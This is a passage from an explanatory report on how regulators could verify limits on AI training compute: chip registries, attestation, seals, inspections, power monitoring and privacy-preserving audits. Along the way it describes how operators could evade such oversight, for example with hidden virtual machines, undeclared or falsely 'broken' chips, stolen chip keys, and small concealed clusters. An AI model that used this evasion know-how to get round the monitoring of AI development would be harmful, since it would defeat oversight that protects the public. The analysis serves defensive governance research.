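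### A careless firm, a smuggler and a state

A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) warns that commercial security features on chips typically aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. How much of the cloud model a regulator can keep depends heavily on who is trying to cheat.

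Most of the cloud attestation model still works against a firm that cuts corners under domestic law. Such a firm resembles the adversary that confidential computing already assumes, an operator or service provider that wants to save money. It also has an address, assets and employees who might report it. Many of its violations would probably come from neglect. Gloria Z writes that if she were an adversary, she would look first for weaknesses left by complacency, such as neglected updates and ignored key revocations. Attestation can reveal old firmware without anyone having to ask the firm. It also makes deliberate cheating harder to excuse, because a manager who might have signed an optimistic compliance form would instead have to tell engineers to fake evidence.

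Against this kind of firm, the law can give a regulator much of the control that Google gets from credentials. The regulator can demand source code, send inspectors and take away a permit. It still has to get many of its reference values from the firm and check them, which is slow and expensive. It also needs a separate way to look for undeclared machines.

Smugglers are a harder case because they have no reason to answer a regulator and may be hard to identify. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that China's Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from Taiwan's TSMC. A fine means little to a shell company with no assets, and attestation can identify a chip without revealing who really owns the company that bought it. Finding the owner requires vetting the buyer. When US officials drafted conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to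 China, they wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia pushed to raise the threshold to tens of thousands, according to Semafor reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker.

On its own, the cloud's method does little against smugglers except let a regulator recognise a chip that replies. Operating licences would help more here than in the other two cases. A smuggled chip that stayed silent would run out of cycles. To keep it going, the shell company would have to apply repeatedly for licences under false pretences, and each application would give the regulator another chance to notice. If a random inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing them. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), measures like these should reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but export controls remain necessary.

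Most of the cloud model fails when the operator is a state. Gloria Z points out that a state might have powerful intelligence agencies, influence over hardware vendors and physical access to the data centre in advance. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's certification keys can produce valid evidence for any measurement, even without the chip. Other countries would have good reason to reject evidence that relied on a vendor in the state under inspection, and that state might distrust a foreign vendor just as much.

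Legal penalties are also weak, since no court can reliably enforce a judgment against a powerful state. Operating licences would require such a state to give other countries a say over whether its own clusters run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of requiring cryptographic agreement from several parties before chips can run. That could stop one rival from issuing licences alone, but the parties would still have to agree on who could block a licence. The chips would also have to enforce licensing decisions inside the state's own buildings, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by states among the problems that still need research. Petrie finds some reassurance in the fact that physical attacks on his licensing scheme would probably need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat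 across thousands of chips, but those obstacles would deter a smuggler more than a government.

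## Can a regulator know that nothing has been left out?

A penalty for failing attestation deters cheating only on the machines that a regulator checks. An operator can avoid the check by leaving a machine out of its declaration, or by doing forbidden work that the evidence doesn't cover.

Attestation is good at proving positive claims, such as "this machine booted this software". One valid piece of evidence is enough if the hardware is sound. But a regulator that limits training often needs proof of a negative claim, namely that no other machine took part and that the declared machines did no other work. No machine can sign evidence for that, because each one measures only itself.

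Some rules require proof only that something happened. If a developer has to show that it ran a safety test on a particular model, evidence from the machines that ran the test could be enough, and the regulator can ignore the rest of the data centre. A rule that the developer must test every model is harder to verify, because the regulator has to know that no untested model exists.

### Two ways to hide computation

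Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the regulator's problem into four subgoals. Companies first declare which large AI clusters they own and what they use them for. The regulator then has to verify that:

- the operator really did the work it declared (1.A)
- that work complied with the rules (1.B)
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work (2.A)
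- no large undeclared clusters exist, whether inside known data centres or elsewhere (2.B).

The attestation that clouds use helps mainly with 1.A and 1.B. Completeness depends on 2.A and 2.B.

Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheating operator needs only one way to evade detection. Suppose a regulator has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden cluster. A rational cheater would build the hidden cluster, so the regulator's actual chance of catching the cheater would be 10%.

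An operator could also combine the two methods. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), an agreement would probably bring nearly all large clusters under monitoring, but violators might keep small secret ones. They could do forbidden research on the secret machines, then hide the subsequent large training run on a monitored cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each subgoal at, say, half the overall limit to guard against violations that are small in each place but large in total.

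### Chips that the operator never enrols

A cloud can look for unlisted servers in its own purchase and assembly records, but a regulator usually starts with the operator's declaration. If a chip is missing from that declaration, nothing would cause it to contact the regulator.

Public data gives a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A government that can demand sales records should do better than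 researchers working from public sources. But it would still have to find the chips, and Epoch has located the facilities housing just 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites.

An evader could use hidden chips for only part of a training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that older, unregistered chips could supplement newer, tracked ones, taking a run past a legal limit without the regulator noticing. The paper suggests that a registry covering most of the world's chips would work better against evaders who spread a run across many sites. Distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and the registry would make those hard to get.

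### Chips that stop replying

Chips break, so a large cluster will always have some that don't reply. If 2% of the chips in a 10,000-chip cluster don't reply, 200 have to be accounted for. A cloud can look up its repair tickets and find out which technician has each part. The regulator has to ask the operator, who might say that all 200 failed when 50 of them are running in another building.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest some ways to check such explanations for AI chips fitted with a separate security processor. Each device would log when it was on or off, and its owner would have to explain the gaps at inspection. Owners would also have to send any chip they reported as broken to a trusted facility for destruction.

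These measures depend on knowing who has each chip. A log is useful only if the operator eventually presents the device that holds it. Aarne and Petrie also point out that a user could stop providing evidence at any time. The threat of punishment could discourage this, but only if the regulator knows which chips that user controls.

### Undeclared work on a machine that passes

A regulator could have a complete list of chips, get a valid reply from every one, and still miss some of the work, as Gloria Z explains. A server can run several virtual machines at once, and a program called the hypervisor creates and manages them. The operator starts one virtual machine with the approved model and the required monitoring, and the regulator checks its evidence. The hypervisor then starts a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring.

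The first machine's evidence is still genuine. It can't reveal the second machine because confidential computing isolates the two machines, which is what a cloud's customers want. The operator can then hide the missing capacity in its records by overstating how much computation the approved work needs. Every GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computation) would appear fully occupied with permitted work.

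The regulator could also ask for evidence about the hypervisor and require it to start only approved virtual machines. This would narrow the gap, but the regulator would have to review the hypervisor's code and trust that nobody altered it after boot. A cloud that checks its own servers has less reason to worry about this, because it wrote or chose the hypervisor.

### What 1% of a cluster can do

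*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Gloria Z gives an example of how little hidden capacity an operator might need to exceed that limit. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator leaves 1% of that capacity out of its reports.

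If *N* is the number of GPUs, *r* is the speed of each one, *s* is the hidden share and *C* is the limit, the time to reach the limit is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *s*).

The whole data centre performs 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the hidden 1% performs 10¹⁷. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls the estimate very rough.

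The time falls in proportion as the cluster or the hidden share grows:

| GPUs in the cluster | 0.1% hidden | 1% hidden | 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |

If a regulator could account for 99% of a 1,000-GPU cluster, the remaining 1% would probably pose little risk. In a 100,000-GPU cluster, the remaining 1% would be enough to break the limit in under two weeks. The same arithmetic applies to capacity hidden in other ways. A hundred GPUs that the operator never enrolled, or falsely reported as broken, would also take 116 days to break the limit.

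These times assume that each hidden GPU runs at the full 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the 116 days would become 289. The choice of limit matters much more. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The hidden 1% of a 10,000-GPU cluster would take 317 years to reach 10²⁷, so a regulator using that limit could tolerate much larger gaps.

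But a high limit may not stay useful for long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. To keep restricting the same capabilities, a regulator would have to keep lowering its limit. The MIRI draft would also require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations, a threshold the hidden 1% would reach in 28 hours.

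### Building an inventory without the operator's help

To find chips that an operator left out, a regulator needs records from somebody else. Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible various sources would be. A "high" rating means that they know of no major technological obstacle. They have low confidence in most of their ratings. The ratings also assume worldwide political will like that in the US after the September 11 attacks, so a regulator with ordinary political support should expect slower progress.

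The most promising source is probably the chipmakers' sales records. Scher and Thiergart rate highly a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, and think governments could set one up in less than a year. Owners would have to update it with every sale. This is realistic because the industry is so concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

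Chips sold before the registry began are harder to trace. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. They expect very high coverage, since a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. They still expect some gaps, partly because a government could press companies in its territory to falsify their records. Sales records also help less when an operator designs its own chips, because the operator and the chipmaker are then the same company. The regulator could instead get production figures from the factory. Scher and Thiergart rate factory inspections as highly feasible within a year.

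A registry needs to tell chips apart, but an operator can copy a printed serial number. Scher and Thiergart prefer an identity based on a secret key or on tiny physical variations in the chip. They rate this as highly feasible too, but think it would take one to three years. Many AI chips already have some form of secure identity, though a determined state may be able to defeat it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that regulators could analyse trade data now, and that chip registries are feasible in the near term. For example, customs data revealed Megaspeed's later imports of Nvidia processors. But customs officers don't record a chip that stays in the country where its maker finished it, and their records don't show where an imported chip goes after it leaves the port.

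Inspectors can also count chips on site, which Scher and Thiergart rate as highly feasible within a year. The inspectors would compare each chip's identity with the registry, then leave cameras to watch for chips entering or leaving. A count works well in the rooms that inspectors see, but for hidden rooms, Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the facility's design, including during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

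### Checking the electricity

A regulator could also compare a building's power use with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a declared cluster of 10,000 should draw about 13. If the operator had secretly added 5,000 more, the extra 6.5 megawatts would be hard to explain.

An extra 100 chips would add only 0.13 megawatts, or 1%. To notice them, the regulator would have to predict the whole building's power use to within less than 1%. Scher and Thiergart say the comparison is difficult if a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

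Comparing power with the number of chips also won't reveal a second virtual machine, because the regulator already expects the chip underneath it to draw power. Baker and colleagues propose attaching sensors to the chips and comparing the readings with the declared work. Hidden work might make the declared work seem unnecessarily slow, or make the chips use more power than that work needs. Baker and colleagues think such measurements would suit rules under which a small undeclared fraction of the work doesn't matter much. A hidden 1% could easily fall within the margin of error.

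Electricity data can also help a regulator look for undeclared buildings. The MIRI draft suggests inspecting any site that uses an unusual amount of power, and notes that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. Satellite images can help too, but both methods are less effective for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and a site that size needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

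A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside. Gloria Z calculates that it could perform 10²⁴ operations in 116 days, the same time the hidden 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre would take. Deliberate concealment makes such sites even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

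For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and treating the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Searching for buildings also wastes effort, because most data centres don't contain AI chips.

### Random checks and the list behind them

Random sampling saves a regulator from inspecting every machine. If an operator has tampered with many machines on its declared list, even a modest random sample will probably include one of them. But a machine that isn't on the list can't be selected, however large the sample. Suppose an operator owns 10,000 chips and declares 9,000. The regulator could inspect all 9,000, find nothing wrong, and still learn nothing about the other 1,000.

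Sampling is more useful when the list comes from someone other than the operator. The regulator could pick chips at random from the maker's sales records and ask the operator to produce them. If the operator had left a tenth of its chips out of its declaration, about a tenth of the sample would be undeclared. Inspectors could also choose racks at random on the data-centre floor and check whether the chips in them are on the declared list. That would expose undeclared chips in a known building, including any missing from the maker's records.

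Baker and colleagues propose extending the first method to cover chips from manufacture to destruction, with a regulator verifying the location and owner of a random sample throughout. Because the list would start at the factory, an operator couldn't remove a chip from it by failing to declare it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking stopped all new chips from escaping, a regulator would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to cover the millions of chips that companies had already sold.

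## What is attestation worth when the operator controls the building?

A regulator with a complete list of chips would know which ones should reply to attestation requests. But the operator's staff can open any server in the building, and attestation reveals little about what they do there.

### What guards add to a signature

A valid signature proves that whoever made it had the private key. To conclude that a particular server runs approved software, the verifier also has to assume that the key has never left the chip and that the chip measured the server's software correctly, neither of which the mathematics can prove.

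Boot measurements don't record who has physical access to a server. Two servers of the same model that load the same software report the same measurements, even if one is in a locked cage in a guarded data centre and the other is on a workbench with its case open and two engineers leaning over it.

A cloud fills this gap with physical security. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as examples, and adds that security has to start before a machine first powers on. Guards and cages limit who can spend time alone with a server. None of these measures appear in the attestation evidence, but together with the cloud's repair and supplier records, they give the cloud good reason to believe that each key is still in its chip.

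When a regulator is the verifier, the guards work for the company under inspection, and the locked cages that protect servers from thieves also keep inspectors out. The operator directs the technicians and writes the repair records, so it could tamper with its own servers and record the work as maintenance.

### What the vendors protect against

Academic researchers have shown that cheap physical attacks can undermine attestation on current server hardware, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel and AMD responded on 28 October 2025. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks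 are out of scope.

That position makes sense for the products' usual customers. Gloria Z explains that the designers of trusted hardware were originally concerned mainly with software attacks, such as an administrator trying to read a customer's data, and left physical security to the cloud. In its guidance on encrypted memory, Intel tells relying parties to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. A hospital renting from a large cloud can follow that advice by choosing a cloud with good security, but a regulator can't choose a different operator to inspect.

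Nvidia's white paper lists the threats that its confidential-computing mode does and doesn't cover. The left-hand column gives Nvidia's exact wording.

| Threat | Nvidia's scope | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "Software attacks" | In | A hostile program tries to read or change protected data |
| "Basic physical attacks" | In | Someone listens in on the connections between components |
| "Software rollback attacks" | In | Someone installs an older version with known flaws |
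| "Cryptographical attacks" | In | Someone attacks the encryption itself |
| "Data rollback and replay attacks" | In | Someone restores old data or resends an old message |
| "Sophisticated physical attacks" | Out | Physical attacks beyond the basic kind |
| "Denial of service attacks" | Out | The operator cuts off a machine's power or network |

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) already gave the same seven entries, with small differences in spelling. Neither list defines where "basic" ends and "sophisticated" begins, which is a problem for a regulator whose opponent may have a well-equipped laboratory.

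Nvidia does close off several routes that an operator's staff would normally have. In confidential mode, the GPU disables its debugging port and gives the server's management controller only basic health information. Blackwell, the newer generation, also encrypts traffic between the GPUs in a server, which Hopper's eight-GPU mode doesn't.

Nvidia appears to promise more physical protection than Intel or AMD, but its confidential mode needs a CPU with Intel's or AMD's confidential computing technology. The CPU runs the virtual machine that checks the GPU and sets up the encrypted connection to it. A regulator who relies on Nvidia's confidential mode therefore also relies on a CPU whose maker excludes physical attacks from the threats it promises to protect against.

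Nvidia's exclusion of denial of service from its threat model also matters more to a regulator than to a customer. When a machine loses power, the customer's service stops, but the private keys inside stay protected. The regulator, however, can no longer monitor the chip, which the operator can later use for something else.

A vendor may release a fix for an attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another problem that requires physical access and falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD still released mitigations for it, starting in December 2025. Some Intel processors also offer optional protection that stores a short check value with each block of memory so that the processor can detect altered data. The check values take up space otherwise used for error-correcting codes, which makes the memory less reliable, as Intel (2026) acknowledges.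 An operator with thousands of servers might well leave the option off unless a regulator required it.

Despite these exclusions, attestation is still useful against a firm that merely cuts corners, because an order to tamper with the company's own servers could easily leak. A state would find it easier to keep such an order secret. Gloria Z thinks that cameras and locked cages ordinarily deter a rogue employee, but that a party to a treaty could steal keys from the hardware relatively easily because the chips are in its own buildings.

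### Who can vouch for a chip

Even a regulator with perfect control of the building would still have to decide whether to trust the company that made the chip. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses at the factory and keeps the matching public key. According to Nertney, all copies of the private key are destroyed during manufacturing. As in Google's scheme, the private key certifies a second key, which signs the evidence. A verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia's certificate authority, the part of the company that vouches for its chips' keys.

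The buyer has to take the destruction of those copies on trust. The consequences of a leak would depend on which key got out:

| Key in the wrong hands | What its holder could do |
|---|---|
| One chip's private key | Sign evidence with any measurements in that chip's name |
| The key that approves firmware | Get genuine chips to load malicious firmware |
| The certificate authority's key | Create valid identities for any number of chips, including chips that don't exist |

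A registry of chips would limit some of this damage. A regulator could reject an invented identity that wasn't on its list, and a key stolen from one chip could impersonate only that chip. To free up 1% of a 10,000-chip cluster, an operator would need 100 stolen keys. But someone with the certificate authority's key could issue a second certificate for a chip already on the list, and the regulator couldn't detect that from the registry. Nvidia can revoke certificates, but only after somebody discovers the problem.

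Nvidia also writes and signs all the firmware that runs on its GPUs, supplies the reference values, and runs the Remote Attestation Service, which it intends as the main way for users to check evidence. A regulator could run the check on its own computers, as Nvidia allows for isolated networks, but it would still depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values. It would also have to keep its list of revoked certificates up to date.

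Clouds accept a similar dependence on their suppliers. Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) said in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, a presentation at the US standards agency NIST, that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone. A large customer can ask for more than a certificate. For example, Google (2023) published its own security review of Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. If a supplier lets a cloud down, the cloud can sue or take its business elsewhere.

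An American agency inspecting an American company could probably accept Nvidia on much the same terms. Under a treaty between the US and China, though, Chinese officials would have no good way to know that the US government hadn't secretly ordered Nvidia to certify false keys.

A chip can also be compromised without its maker's knowledge. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examine threats from design to fabrication and conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* summarises their findings, saying that an adversary could hide a flaw in a circuit design bought from another company, alter the chemical make-up of the silicon, or substitute a different chip inside the package. Nobody can patch such a flaw after the chip is in use.

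Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks on chips where an attack would do the most damage. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. These measures could give rivals better grounds for trust than a vendor's assurances, though chipmakers would have to open some closely guarded factories and records.

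### Seals and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure is a sealed case, perhaps with sensors, that shows whether someone has opened it. It makes physical attacks riskier because the operator can't open a server without leaving a trace. Harack and colleagues consider enclosures of different sizes, which could surround a single accelerator, a rack or a whole room.

Small enclosures exclude more of the operator's staff, but a large cluster needs thousands of enclosures, each with openings for power, cooling and data. Sealing a whole room takes fewer seals, but technicians have to work inside it, so the regulator has to watch them.

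Repairs would be a constant burden. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, each in its own sealed enclosure, and 5% need physical repair each year. Those repairs would break 5,000 seals a year, or about 14 a day, and someone the regulator trusts would have to supervise each repair or inspect the result. Most broken seals would have an innocent explanation, which would make it easier for the operator to hide any it broke on purpose.

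The regulator also has to trust the seal. The operator may know how to copy a seal it supplied itself, but if a rival state supplies the seal, the operator may worry that the sensors inside will be used to spy on it. Discovering a broken seal is also too late to protect a key that has already been taken from the chip. Evidence signed with the stolen key would look normal until someone inspected the enclosure.

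Inspections can reveal things that no measurement covers, such as an open case or an unexplained cable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests starting with remote location checks based on response times and using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This would save a lot of travel, and it suits export control, where a missing or distant chip is the main warning sign.

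Inspections triggered by problems in the attestation evidence work less well against an operator that has stolen a key, because it can sign evidence that passes every check. A regulator would therefore need some random visits too. Even a random visit might find a server that looks untouched, since copying a key doesn't remove it. Continuous monitoring is stronger than occasional visits, but it puts the regulator's staff or cameras in the building permanently.

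Verification designs meant to minimise trust still need control of the site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding verification equipment to existing AI hardware, in principle using off-the-shelf parts, but physical security, including access controls and guards, is a prerequisite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a design that needs no processor that both sides trust, but it assumes physical monitoring of the facility to prevent traffic from bypassing its equipment.

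### Open designs and shared keys

Caliptra and OpenTitan address the problem of trusting the chipmaker by publishing designs for roots of trust. Outsiders can look for flaws or hidden features before anyone makes the chip, and rival states could study the same design. Manufacturers already use some open security designs in commercial products, and Gloria Z gives Chromebooks as an example. She also thinks that components shared between parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as much of modern cryptography did.

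But a public design doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. The factory could change the circuit, and destroying one chip to examine it under a microscope doesn't prove that the next one is unaltered. Letting an auditor into the factory helps, but Gloria Z points out that everyone else then has to trust the auditor. An open design also doesn't determine who puts the keys into the chips or who keeps the certificate authority's key.

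Requiring keys from several parties would make false certificates harder to create. For example, each server could carry one root of trust from a US supplier and another from a Chinese supplier, and a verifier could accept evidence only if both signed it. A dishonest supplier could then not vouch for a machine without the other's signature. The two roots of trust would need to measure the software independently, because otherwise both could sign the same false measurement.

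Several keys offer less protection against the operator, who can physically attack the chips one by one if they all sit in the same server. Adding a key could also create a new dispute about espionage, because each supplier may fear that the other's chip contains a backdoor. Gloria Z notes that identities based on tiny physical variations, which Scher and Thiergart suggest for chip registries, could also reduce the need to trust the maker's handling of keys. The verifier would still need a reliable record of which identity belongs to which chip.

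### Putting the chips in somebody else's building

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring sensitive AI work to take place in facilities run by a host that both sides trust. The host's guards and technicians would then have no stake in hiding a violation, and attestation would regain much of the physical protection it has in a cloud.

Intel describes a way for the owner of a group of machines to show which ones it controls, by identifying their platform certificates during attestation. A trusted host could give the regulator a list of those certificates, and the regulator could reject evidence from any other machine. The list would tie each piece of evidence to a company responsible for physically protecting the machine, which an ordinary certificate from a chipmaker doesn't do.

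The regulator would still be relying on the host's word. A certificate can't show that a guard refused a bribe or that a machine on the list never left the building. The regulator would need to audit the host, and the host would have to be independent enough to report a customer worth billions of dollars.

This arrangement seems most practical for firms that already rent their computing power. A company that owns its clusters would have to move them or hand over control of its buildings, and a state would have to accept that outsiders could lock it out of machines it considers vital to national security. Rival states might agree to a neutral host for a small facility that checks samples of declared work, but they would find it much harder to agree on one for all their largest clusters.

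## What can a regulator verify if the operator withholds the raw measurements?

Guards and seals protect the machines that sign the evidence, but a regulator also needs to know what the evidence contains. Google's verifier receives every measurement from every server. An operator may refuse to give a regulator the same access, and even an honest one has good reasons to refuse.

### What raw evidence gives away

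Nvidia's H100 signs an attestation report that contains plain text as well as hashes, as Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain in *Hopper Confidential Computing* (2023). The text includes the GPU's model type, its driver and firmware versions, and whether the operator has divided it into smaller GPUs.

The version numbers would help an attacker most. Someone who knows that a cluster runs last spring's firmware can look up the flaws the vendor has fixed since. A regulator that collected version numbers from every operator would hold a list of unpatched AI servers across the country, and hackers would want to steal it.

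Each chip also signs with its own key, so anyone who collects the evidence can count the chips and notice when one moves to another building. If the operator also hands over attestation policies like Google's, which record every component and its position in the machine, the regulator gets a parts list and some of the cluster's layout.

A hash of the operator's custom software shows which servers run it and how often it changes, even though it doesn't reveal the code. Evidence that covers applications and models reveals more, because anyone can hash an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and search the evidence for a match. If 2,000 servers switch to a new model overnight, a competitor might guess that the operator has a new customer.

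### A hash needs a reference value

In a hypothetical example, a regulator requests the hash of one firmware file from each of 1,000 servers. The operator sends the first two columns of this table and withholds the third.

| Hash | Number of servers | Operator's private list |
|---|---|---|
| 7be1… | 940 | Version 3.2, current |
| c04a… | 60 | Version 3.1, has a known flaw |

Suppose the operator shares only a hash of each server's measurements, and 60 of the 1,000 hashes differ from the rest. The regulator can see that those 60 servers are different, but can't tell whether they missed an update or received one early, or whether the law allows either version. Even if all 1,000 hashes matched, every server could be running the same forbidden software.

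The vendor usually holds the reference values for GPU firmware. Nvidia's verifier compares an H100's evidence with a "Golden RIM", a reference integrity manifest that lists the expected measurements. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives the status of these manifests for different firmware versions. The operator holds the reference values for its own kernel or training code. The regulator could calculate those independently only by obtaining the source code, building the software and hashing the result.

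Withholding hashes is most useful when the vendor publishes its firmware, because an attacker who sees a server's hash can match it against the hashes of the published versions and learn which one the server runs. Hashes of private software are safer to disclose, but they are of little use to the regulator until the operator explains them.

### Four compromises

A regulator could accept something less than the raw measurements, or look at them without taking them away.

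| Arrangement | What the regulator learns | Whom it must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor reports pass or fail | Whether a machine met the vendor's policy | The vendor | Very little per check |
| An agreed program checks the data in protected hardware | The answers to agreed questions | The hardware's maker, and its own review of the program | Reviewing the program, and slower computation |
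| The operator supplies a cryptographic proof | That a precisely defined computation gave a certain result | The mathematics and the proof software | Often dozens to thousands of times the original computation |
| Inspectors read the values on site | The raw values on the day of the visit | Its inspectors and their equipment, and the chip's maker | Staff, travel and the risk of spying |

The vendor's verdict is the easiest to obtain, because Nvidia's verifier already produces a pass-or-fail report on whether a GPU is correctly set up for confidential computing. That report could support a rule requiring genuine chips with approved firmware, but the regulator couldn't learn from it what the chips were computing.

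The regulator would also be adopting a standard that the vendor wrote for its customers. A version with a newly discovered flaw might keep passing until the vendor withdrew the reference values for it. The regulator could supply a nonce and ask for a signed verdict that includes it and identifies the policy used. This would at least let the regulator confirm that the verdict was new and notice when the standard changed. The vendor still couldn't judge the operator's own software unless the operator gave it reference values for that software.

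### A program that both sides have inspected

The second compromise moves the check into the isolated hardware of a TEE, where neither side can see the other's secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this approach to test AI models:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test questions.
2. A TEE starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key, and provides evidence that the key belongs to that image.
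3. The developer and the auditor check the evidence. The developer then encrypts its model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test.
4. The TEE runs the test and publishes a single overall score, with signed hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

The auditor tests the model without seeing it, and the questions stay hidden from the developer, who therefore can't train the model to answer them. A user can later check that the model answering a request has the same hash as the one that was tested.

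Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. According to the paper's price table, the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. In their introduction, they give the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary CPU computing and 21.7 times that of GPU computing, but the 21.7 figure compares a GPU with a CPU that has no TEE. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

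Most of that overhead comes from using CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues think that using GPUs with confidential computing could reduce it to about five times. The regulator would still have to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype is Amazon, itself a cloud operator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers so that each party can choose a result it trusts, but one broken TEE could then leak the model or the test.

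Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes two systems that attest to other facts about a model. Laminator (2025) can show that:

- a dataset has a stated mix of attributes, such as age groups
- a model came from a particular dataset and training configuration
- a model achieved a certain score on a test
- a model gave a particular answer to a query.

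The TEE signs the result together with hashes of the data and model, so the regulator doesn't need to see the data or the model. Laminator added at most 0.32% to training time and 2.05% to the dataset check. For a single answer, the overhead ranged from 39% to 3,955%, because a small model can answer much faster than the hardware can produce evidence. Attesting a signing key once and using it for many answers reduced the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%.

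Laminator works only with small models that sort data into categories. Its 2026 successor, PAL*M, handles language models, using an Intel processor and an H100. When training data is too large for protected memory, the operator could show the TEE one dataset on disk and then swap in another, so PAL*M hashes each record as the training program reads it. Training often reads records at random, so PAL*M uses a hash that gives the same final value in any order. This added 5.66% to training time, compared with 0.01% when the data fitted in protected memory.

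Those overheads would be easy to accept, but PAL*M runs on one CPU and one GPU, so it can't yet cover a training run spread over thousands of GPUs. Asokan also says its guarantees are uncertain if someone attacks the program while it runs.

A regulator could use a similar program to check boot evidence. The program would take in the operator's raw measurements and private reference list, then report whether any server ran firmware with a known flaw. The regulator would need to confirm that the list was accurate, perhaps by having an independent reviewer check each entry against the software.

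Both sides would also have to agree on the questions in advance, because the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can identify one firmware version among 1,024. If the program ran in the operator's building, the physical attacks on TEEs would still be a concern, which is one reason to favour the separate, jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

### Proof without disclosure

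A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for AI models. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters so that the operator can't change them later. The operator then expresses the model's calculations as equations and proves that the hidden values satisfy all of them.

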